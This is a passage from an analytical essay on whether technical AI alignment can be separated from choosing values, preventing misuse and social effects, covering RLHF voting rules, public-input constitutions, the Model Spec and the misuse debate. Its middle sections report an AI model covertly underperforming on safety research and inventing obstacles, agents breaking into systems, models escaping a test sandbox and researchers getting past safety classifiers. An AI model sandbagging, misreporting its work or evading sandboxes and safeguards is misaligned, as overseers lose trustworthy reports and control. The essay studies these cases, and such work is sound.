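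A product with a missing document may still be safe, and the organisations reported their own figures. But faults in such software can stay hidden. An error in a tool that calculates patients' risk of heart disease went uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Full compliance with the scheme is possible, since 13 organisations reported it, one of them with 50 products. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that nobody monitors compliance centrally, and want external accountability and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases.

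Named owners and agreed handovers therefore only partly answer the objection, because somebody independent also has to check that the handovers happen. For the telephone company's agent, the developer could document the model's known faults and intended uses, the company could assess the risks to its customers, and a regulator could inspect both documents. The call centre staff would still lose their jobs, and neither the developer nor the company would have to list this, because it is neither a fault in the model nor a misuse of it. Someone outside the supply chain would have to take responsibility for what happens to the staff.

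## Whether technical work can be neutral about values

Under the narrow view, engineers build a method for making an AI system pursue a target, and a government, company or user chooses the values that the target reflects. Google DeepMind relies on this division in its agenda, where it expects its methods to work for targets that regulators set. But the division is clean only if the method works about equally well for every target. If it makes some values easy to build in and others nearly impossible, the engineers have narrowed the choice before anyone else makes it.

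### Content indifference

In a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, which studies how AI and social institutions shape each other, Peli Grietzer uses the term "content indifference" for the assumption that people can fully separate the technical problem of aligning an AI to some values from the governance problem of choosing them. Grietzer finds this assumption in what the institute calls the Berkeley Model of alignment, after a research group at UC Berkeley. According to that model, the main task is to teach AI agents what humans value, and agents that haven't learned this will want to take over.

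Grietzer accepts that somebody might discover a fully generic way to give an AI system goals, perhaps by reading them from people's brains, but finds it equally plausible that different values have different "type-signatures". In programming, a type-signature specifies the kinds of input and output a function handles, so a function that expects a number can't take a sentence. Waiting time is easy to express as a score to minimise, for instance, while tact may be easier to convey through examples. Grietzer also expects early AI systems to change what people believe and how the economy works, which would influence the values people choose for later systems.

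The essay gives no example of a value that a particular training method cannot express, so it offers a reason for doubt but no evidence. One reader suspected that it attacked a straw man. The objection is partly fair, since few researchers would say that every method suits every value, and Grietzer concedes that the Berkeley Model no longer dominates technical research as it once did. But people often plan as if every method did suit every value, whether or not they would defend that assumption.

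### Gabriel's argument

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, had already examined much the same assumption in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He calls it the "simple thesis", the idea that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like afterwards. He notes that some people who believe this also infer that the philosophy can be left until later.

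Gabriel's main counterexample is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward over time. Act utilitarianism, which says the right action is the one that creates the most happiness, has the same structure. Gabriel therefore expected engineers to find it easier to align such an agent with utilitarianism than with theories that don't maximise anything. A right not to be tortured, for instance, is supposed to hold however much others would benefit from violating it. Engineers can add constraints to an optimiser, but the most promising method in 2020 required them to specify every constraint fully in advance, and the agent then respected the constraints only approximately. Other moral theories would require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test its reasons before acting, which was well beyond most systems at the time.

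That last difficulty has largely gone. Current models can discuss reasons at length, and a developer can write down a right in plain English and train a model on it. Engineers can now at least state far more values to a machine, which favours the simple thesis. But developers still commonly train models by turning principles into scores and maximising the scores, so a model may treat a right as one more thing to weigh. Gabriel concluded only that the methods might influence which values people can encode. He kept the simple thesis as a design goal, which he called "value-open design" and which engineers would have to pursue deliberately.

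His other argument has held up better. Engineers can't avoid choosing values by having a system learn them from people, because somebody still has to decide which people it learns from and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths. Even a perfect record of what people do would not settle what they ought to do, because people can be wrong.

Anwar and colleagues' 2024 survey adds a more mundane reason that technical work tends to favour some values, which is that they are easier to measure. The telephone company can count how many complaints its agent closes in an hour. Finding out whether customers understood what they agreed to would take interviews, so a team with a deadline will probably train on the count without anyone having decided that speed matters more than understanding.

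Researchers have done little to counteract this. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found comparatively little work on which values to choose, and most of that work was conceptual and didn't propose usable processes. According to the review, separating the normative from the technical is a convenient way to narrow a paper, but it obscures how the two interact.

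### A voting rule inside the training method

One such interaction can be proved mathematically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that reflects their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If answer a has the score u(a) and answer b has the score u(b), the probability that a person prefers a is:

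exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and that people's choices scatter around it. But people also disagree because they want different things, and the reward model has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative.

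The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the option that wins more often on average must get the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

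Suppose the telephone company wants to train its agent to handle customers who ask to cancel. The agent could cancel at once (A), mention one cheaper plan and then cancel (B), or make several offers before cancelling (C). Of the people giving feedback, 60% just want to leave and rank A over B over C. The other 40% hope for a better deal and rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each option to each of the others.

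| Option | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cancel at once | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: one offer, then cancel | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: several offers | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority would pick A, which beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. The reward model gives its highest score to B, because B has the highest total. (Dividing the totals to get averages doesn't change the order.)

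B is a defensible result, since nobody ranks it last and a good mediator might well suggest it. But Borda count and majority rule are rival ideas of what a group wants, and whoever adopted the training method has chosen between them, probably without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on voting and machine learning, points out that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for making collective decisions. It therefore calls alignment pipelines "not value-neutral".

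The outcome in this example also depends on decisions that look purely technical. If the company never asks about option C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60% to 40% and the agent cancels at once. An engineer who adds C to the list for completeness changes that result. The people giving feedback can also change it by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A, the majority's first choice, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to create incentives to lie in this way.

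Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but some poor students never find out how they could pay for university. They prove that no algorithm can always identify the option with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it gets. They don't claim that the average is always the better guide, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

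None of this matters much when people roughly agree. If individual differences are random and affect every option in the same way, Borda count and average benefit generally produce the same ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of answers, and the model changes as developers collect more data. The theorem therefore describes the reward model in an idealised setting and won't predict exactly what a commercial chatbot does.

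Engineers can do something about hidden context without deciding whose preferences are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labelling which was which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Their own method learns a range of possible scores for each answer, so it can detect where the two groups of judgments conflict. One version of it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% of the time once they penalised answers with a wide range of scores. The penalty left its accuracy at judging helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. The method reveals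 the disagreement, but penalising disputed answers is also a choice about values, one that suits requests for bomb-making instructions better than questions about the Pell Grant.

### Two experiments in public input

If a training method has to combine people's values, developers can at least do it openly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on principles from the public. The project is also about the closest thing there is to a direct test of whether developers can load different values into the same method.

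The project recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers scored each proposal by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A proposal with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45, below one with 70% support in both, which scores 0.49. The researchers chose this rule so that a majority could not simply outvote a smaller group. The rule is as much a political choice as Borda count, but the researchers made it deliberately and published it.

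The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, and turned them into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. They then trained one model with the public's constitution and another with the standard one Anthropic used for its Claude models, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

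The public model showed less social bias than the standard model on all nine dimensions of a common test, including disability. The two scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

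This is good evidence for the narrow view. The researchers changed the values, left the training method alone, and got a model whose behaviour shifted roughly toward the new values with almost no loss of ability. But they had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution, and because the two constitutions share half their content, the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with any set of values.

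The training method also affected which of the public's values went into the constitution and in what form. The researchers removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because training a model on a constitution can't give it the means to do that. They limited the list to 95 ideas partly because they feared that a constitution of a different length might not work with their training algorithm. Because the algorithm needed instructions for choosing between two answers, they reworded every statement to begin "Choose the response that". This turned a flat rule against doing something into a preference for the answer that does it less, which is close to what Gabriel feared would happen to rights. The researchers left the model to work out what to do when principles conflict, although most hard questions about values are conflicts of this kind.

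OpenAI's 2025 trial of collective alignment started from particular cases instead of general rules. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked possible answers, and OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. A model looked for patterns and tested whether a change to the Spec would bring the rankings closer together, and a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs that a user was suicidal, an inference the automated process missed. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model it used to apply the Spec had been trained on human preferences, which probably affected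 how it interpreted the rules, and that a different model might have produced different proposals. The comparison between the public's values and the company's therefore relied on a model that already reflected certain values.

The result was a set of changes to a document, and OpenAI didn't report how they affected a model's behaviour. We learn more about behavioural effects from Huang and colleagues' smaller constitution. Their participants also had more influence over the content, since they could propose rules, while OpenAI's participants judged prompts that the company had selected.

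### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation and requires models to understand what people intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example: a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it shows them this assumption and lets them correct it.

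The Spec combines faithfulness to intent, which sounds like the neutral method that the narrow view needs, with a decision about whose intent comes first. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. For the telephone company's agent, this puts the company above the customer. The other four values restrict what either can ask for. The Spec therefore contains both a theory of intent alignment and answers about values, which any real product would need.

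It isn't always clear which parts of OpenAI's Model Spec are about values. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that style should adapt to each user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the cuts affected passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the Spec's values. If the choice of training method didn't depend at all on the values being taught, OpenAI could teach new values by rerunning its old method. But OpenAI may want a method that works better for any set of values, so this is weak support for Grietzer. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual elements of the Spec as OpenAI learns from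 real use, which is a practical form of Gabriel's value-open design.

### When a model's scruples affect its work

AI agents now do some technical alignment research, so the values developers train into them can affect that research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that this seems to have happened with its GPT-6 Astra model. Its researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an evaluation of whether models sabotage work, was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

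OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of OpenAI's report, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

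Most of the gap remained after OpenAI removed the cases in which Astra openly refused (leaving 5 percentage points) and those in which its written reasoning included a decision to withhold help (leaving 4.7 points). The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

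Readers of the report disagreed about how sinister this was. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks like training other models to get around safeguards. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

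If that explanation is right, the model's reluctance to help with harm, which developers wanted, spread to work where they didn't want it and made the model less honest about what it had done. In that case, a team could not leave the choice of values to the end as a separate adjustment, because each choice might change how faithfully the model does everything else.

But OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and one of the automated graders used in that training somewhat favoured covert underperformance over openly refusing or doing the complete job. A faulty grader is an ordinary technical problem. OpenAI could also remove the gap by subtracting the effect of one training dataset from the finished model, though further experiments didn't show that this dataset was the whole explanation. Ethical doubt was associated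 with the poor work but may not have caused it, since something else in the training may have produced both.

The finding is therefore modest evidence against separability. Astra's behaviour was a failure of intent alignment by the narrowest definition, because OpenAI would have preferred an open refusal for many of these tasks. A researcher with a narrow agenda could study it without judging whether the tasks were objectionable. The earlier model's results also suggest that a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests without this side effect.

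### Two problems that depend on each other

A defender of the narrow view can accept nearly all of this and reply that one problem can depend on another and still be separate from it. The treatments a hospital can offer depend on what chemists can make, but chemists don't decide which patients the hospital treats first. Christiano's definition also avoids much of the trouble with voting rules, because it concerns an AI that serves one person or organisation, whose wishes it takes as given.

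Building an assistant for one person doesn't entirely avoid the problem of combining conflicting judgments. Developers usually train on comparisons from many people even when the finished assistant will serve one. Hidden context, meaning influences on a judgment that the training data doesn't record, also arises with a single person, who may judge some answers for helpfulness and others for safety, or change their mind from one day to the next. The training method still has to combine those judgments, and it does so in a way the person didn't choose.

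Grietzer doesn't conclude that alignment should include the choice of values either. He expects the future of AI to depend on both technical safety engineering and institutional reform, which he sees as complementary, and he is wary of calling the reform "institutional alignment". Gabriel wanted people in the two areas to work together. Both positions are compatible with separate agendas, as long as the people writing each agenda read the other.

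The reply does imply more work for technical researchers than its defenders tend to mention. A city that wants its citizens to rank candidates needs voting machines that can read rankings, so the engineers have to know which voting systems the legislature might adopt. Choosing the system is still the legislature's job, not an open problem in electronics. But if a machine counted every election by Borda's method without the legislature knowing, its engineers would be best placed to notice, and they would have a duty to tell the legislature and to build a machine that could count in other ways. Even a narrow alignment agenda should include the equivalent work on training methods.

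## Whether preventing misuse is an alignment problem

Suppose a criminal asks an AI model for an email that will persuade an accountant to open an attachment, and the model writes a very good one. By Christiano's definition, the model is aligned with the criminal. Yet recent alignment agendas include work on preventing such misuse. Whether that work counts as alignment depends on whose intentions the model should follow.

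If alignment means doing what the user intends, a refusal is a failure of alignment, even when refusing is right. If it means doing what the developer intends, and the developer forbids fraud, then a model that writes a fraudulent email for a user has failed, and preventing misuse looks like ordinary alignment work.

A developer can also restrict a model for its own reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards limited how much it would help people develop advanced language models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, while critics suspected that it didn't want to help its competitors. Anthropic at first planned not to tell users when a weaker model was answering instead, but dropped that plan after protests. If Fable had secretly passed a rival's engineer to a weaker model, it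 would have been aligned with Anthropic whether the company wanted to avoid speeding up AI development or avoid helping competitors.

If society's intentions are the standard, any harmful use is a failure of alignment, including use by the developer or a government. This standard comes closest to what people fear. But engineers can't train a model on society's intentions until somebody specifies them, and people disagree about many uses, such as police surveillance. The standard is also close to the broad definition that Christiano rejected.

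### What the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor ask where a defence against misuse would work, rather than whether to call it alignment. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that whether a use is safe usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, but so might an email from a marketing department or a real colleague. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

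They find the same problem with homework and propaganda. A model lacks the information to determine whether an essay it is writing is homework. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. According to research they cite, true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because the reviewer may have hundreds of requests, and perhaps an actual attack, to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor still want researchers to test models for dangerous abilities,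 but as an early warning for defenders. They would prefer outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that proves its model can run a hacking campaign must then admit that it is releasing such a model.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their original example was intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that the model can't know about consent either. They accepted the correction in a footnote and added that many developers refuse to produce any nudes. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

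That footnote weakens the claim in the essay's title. It means that a defence inside the model is still possible when the model lacks information about the circumstances, but the defence will also block many harmless requests, which is sometimes worth it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million biology questions come from people who want to hurt someone, and that a filter stops 99 of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It would then turn away about 50,000 harmless questions, or roughly 500 for each malicious one. Many people would accept that to prevent an epidemic, though nobody would to prevent spam.

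### Planes, cockpit doors and agents

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI law and policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it, and blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A law teacher made a related complaint in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. The teacher noted that terrorists have used planes as weapons, and regulators still care a great deal about how safe planes are in ordinary use.

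Aviation supports O'Keefe's position quite well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments tightened airport screening, a defence outside the plane, and required stronger cockpit doors, a defence built into it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they say that aligning models is not useless. They and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how often there is a useful safeguard against misuse that can be built into the model itself.

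A more serious objection is that the argument leaves out systems that cause harm without being asked. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no user had hidden a criminal purpose from them. Email scanners and account reviews may limit the damage in such a case, but somebody also has to study the models to find out why the agents did it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is primarily about misuse, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, where a model games its measure of success. The objection therefore applies to the essay's title, and to anyone who cites the essay against alignment research in general.

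Agents also weaken the argument about misuse. The essay describes a hypothetical AI system that carries out a whole attack, from searching social media for information about the victim to stealing the data and hiding the traces. A model that did all of this would have plenty of context. The phishing example still holds, because a criminal who needs only a persuasive email can ask for only that, but it is less typical of how people use models than it was in 2024.

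### Limits that should hold in any context

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes formally separating the two problems. It defines capability control as setting boundaries on what a model may do and enforcing them even against people trying to get past them. David Krueger, one of its four authors, also worked on the agenda of Anwar and colleagues.

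Their first reason is that alignment depends heavily on context. Material that is appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and a model that follows human intentions has to tell the difference. But they argue that some limits should hold regardless of who is asking or why, such as never giving detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

The second reason is practical. Developers who see these limits as a by-product of alignment may concentrate on how they train the model, even though they could also keep dangerous material out of the training data or use separate software to check requests and answers once the model is in use. These methods fail in different ways, so Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine them.

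They also suspect that capability control causes most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that people attribute to alignment. For instance, a chatbot that refuses a harmless question about bleach may understand what the user wants but be stopped by an overly broad restriction. If they are right, the annoyance with inoffensive chatbots that worried Christiano is misdirected at alignment. Their conjecture is hard to test because developers currently train for alignment and capability control at once.

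The first reason is not fully decisive, because a developer can intend an absolute limit, and a model aligned with that developer would then respect it in every context. A better reason for the separation is that the limit has to hold even when the model is fooled or has bad motives. Intent alignment gives a model the right motives, but a well-meaning model can still be fooled, and a model with bad motives won't respect a limit just because it exists. A limit that holds in both cases protects against criminals and against the model itself. For example, a model that has really lost the ability to design a pathogen can't design one for a terrorist or on its own initiative.

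Preventing misuse does not require a separate agenda. Siddiqui and colleagues note that many alignment methods also work for capability control, so the same researchers will often do both. The paper is about what to aim for and leaves open who decides which capabilities are impermissible.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's current products let us see these pieces separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on 9 November, that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences.

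According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, to show the limits of the approach, that the only way to ensure that a model never helped bioterrorists was for it to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Fable, which a leading company was selling two years later, comes fairly close to refusing that broadly.

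The two products share the alignment part of the arrangement. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), and most were impossible to solve without breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June. This is progress on intent alignment in the narrowest sense, although the new models also suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The result does not help determine whether a customer is a criminal.

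Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests. That is alignment by the developer's standard and the opposite by the user's.

Fable and Mythos differ mainly in their security measures. Fable relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering. For Mythos, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. These measures don't change the model's motives. They also aren't capability control in the strict sense, because the model still has the ability and Anthropic supplies it to some customers but not others.

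The verification programmes are partly an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. If a model can't determine a user's purpose from a request, the company can use an application form to find out who the user is.

But deciding who passes, which fields to restrict and how many honest users to turn away is governance, even though the last looks like an engineering setting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made its classifiers block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked clearly safe got through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that at the June launch the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

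Anthropic has since relaxed its biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but kept barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Better classifiers can both miss fewer attacks and block fewer researchers, and making them is technical work that belongs on somebody's research agenda. But with any given classifier, the developer has to choose between missing more attacks and blocking more researchers, and the researchers who are blocked, such as a virologist at a small university, have no say in that choice.

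Restricting access also works only for a limited time. Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once a model reaches some level of ability, the cost of matching it falls dramatically. Keeping an ability out of criminals' hands is therefore a poor goal over more than a couple of years, but a developer can give defenders a head start. Mozilla uses Mythos to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that version 5.2 roughly doubled what the previous version's scans had found. A browser with fewer flaws is the kind of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

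### Three weeks in June

The US government has already overruled Anthropic's judgment about its safeguards once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

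The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models already on the market could do everything the report had demonstrated. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. It also quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

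On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. Fable came back the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The public argument was about a safeguard and hardly about what the model was trying to do. Technical work helped end it because Anthropic could offer a better classifier, but a classifier couldn't settle whether a small gap in the safeguard justified withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to draft a scale for the severity of such gaps. One criterion is how much more an attacker can do with the gap than with existing tools, which is much the same as the "marginal risk" that Narayanan and Kapoor asked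 researchers to assess in 2024. Researchers can measure this risk, but a public authority should decide how much is too much. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The process in June was not transparent, and no law had been written for it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order was an unpublished letter and that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register. An executive order issued ten days earlier said it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps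 amount to licensing without authority from Congress.

The administration finished its framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. In an earlier article, he imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other. The example is hypothetical, but it shows a real weakness of restricted access, which gives power to whoever chooses the trusted partners.

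### Users with permission

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, generalises this problem in *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. One danger is that AI lets weak actors, such as a terrorist group, do far more harm than before. The other is that AI gives already powerful people much more power over everyone else. The head of an AI company might use it to seize control of a country, or a government might use it to make itself impossible to remove.

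Refusals, classifiers and the removal of dangerous knowledge address misuse by terrorists. They do little about would-be tyrants, who can have the safeguards switched off. Computer security keeps thieves out, but another commenter had told Shlegeris that the greater risk is people who are fully authorised to use the system. Shlegeris thinks discussions of misuse tend to blur the two dangers, so that work against terrorists appears to deal with tyrants as well. Against tyrants, he mainly wants transparency, so that a small group can't gain that much power without others noticing.

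One reader thought he had gone slightly too far. If a company's ordinary models reliably refuse to help with a coup, a chief executive who wants to stage one has to get a version without refusals, and the company can require several people to approve access to it. Robust refusals would then make the governance easier to build. The reader accepted that refusals would hardly help against powerful people doing more routine things, such as increasing surveillance of dissidents.

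In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating misuse and misalignment together, as the work of "misaligned coalitions" of people and AI systems. He says defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. This is a sensible approach for a power company protecting its grid. It is less useful to a developer, which has to know whether to retrain a model or close an account, and which can't use either remedy against a government.

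A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how little the model may matter in such a case. EFF, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, says the government imposed sanctions because the company had publicly refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. The sanctions could have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, but a court temporarily blocked them with a preliminary injunction. Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, and later managers could reverse it.

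## Whether effects on work and governance are alignment problems

Effects on work and governance are harder to fit into an alignment agenda than value selection or dual use, because they can be harmful even when every system does what its operator wants. The telephone company's call centre staff lose their jobs because its agent works as intended. Governance can also fail when every AI company has a model that does exactly what the company wants, because the companies could still race each other into releasing models that none of them has tested properly.

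### Aligned with the operator or with everyone

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use economics to describe this kind of failure. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct and social alignment diverge when there are externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who didn't agree to them.

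In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes politics much more polarised. If this dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model is directly aligned and the failure is social. The model behaves identically in both cases, and an engineer could write the same fix for both, but Mark would install it only if the polarisation dismayed him.

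Social alignment requires somebody to work out what society wants. In principle, a social welfare function does this by giving every possible outcome a score. Suppose the telephone company saves $3 million a year by replacing 100 people, who each lose $20,000 a year. If the function adds up everyone's money, the change raises the score, since the gains exceed the losses by $1 million. The change may well lower the score under a function that counts only the position of the worst-off person, unless the company shares its savings with the staff.

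Korinek and Balwit don't expect people to agree on one function. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking unless it lets one person dictate every choice. They settle for a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, and call a system socially misaligned if its choices contradict that ranking.

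The telephone company's agent probably isn't misaligned by this test. People disagree about whether a company should cut jobs to save money, and Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a lot of value but eliminates some jobs may well be worth having. They suggest that nearly everyone would object, however, to a superhuman AI that displaced all human labour before people were assured of enough to live on. Their definition can classify a system that eliminates every job, but it gives little guidance on one that eliminates a tenth of them, which is the kind of case governments are more likely to face first.

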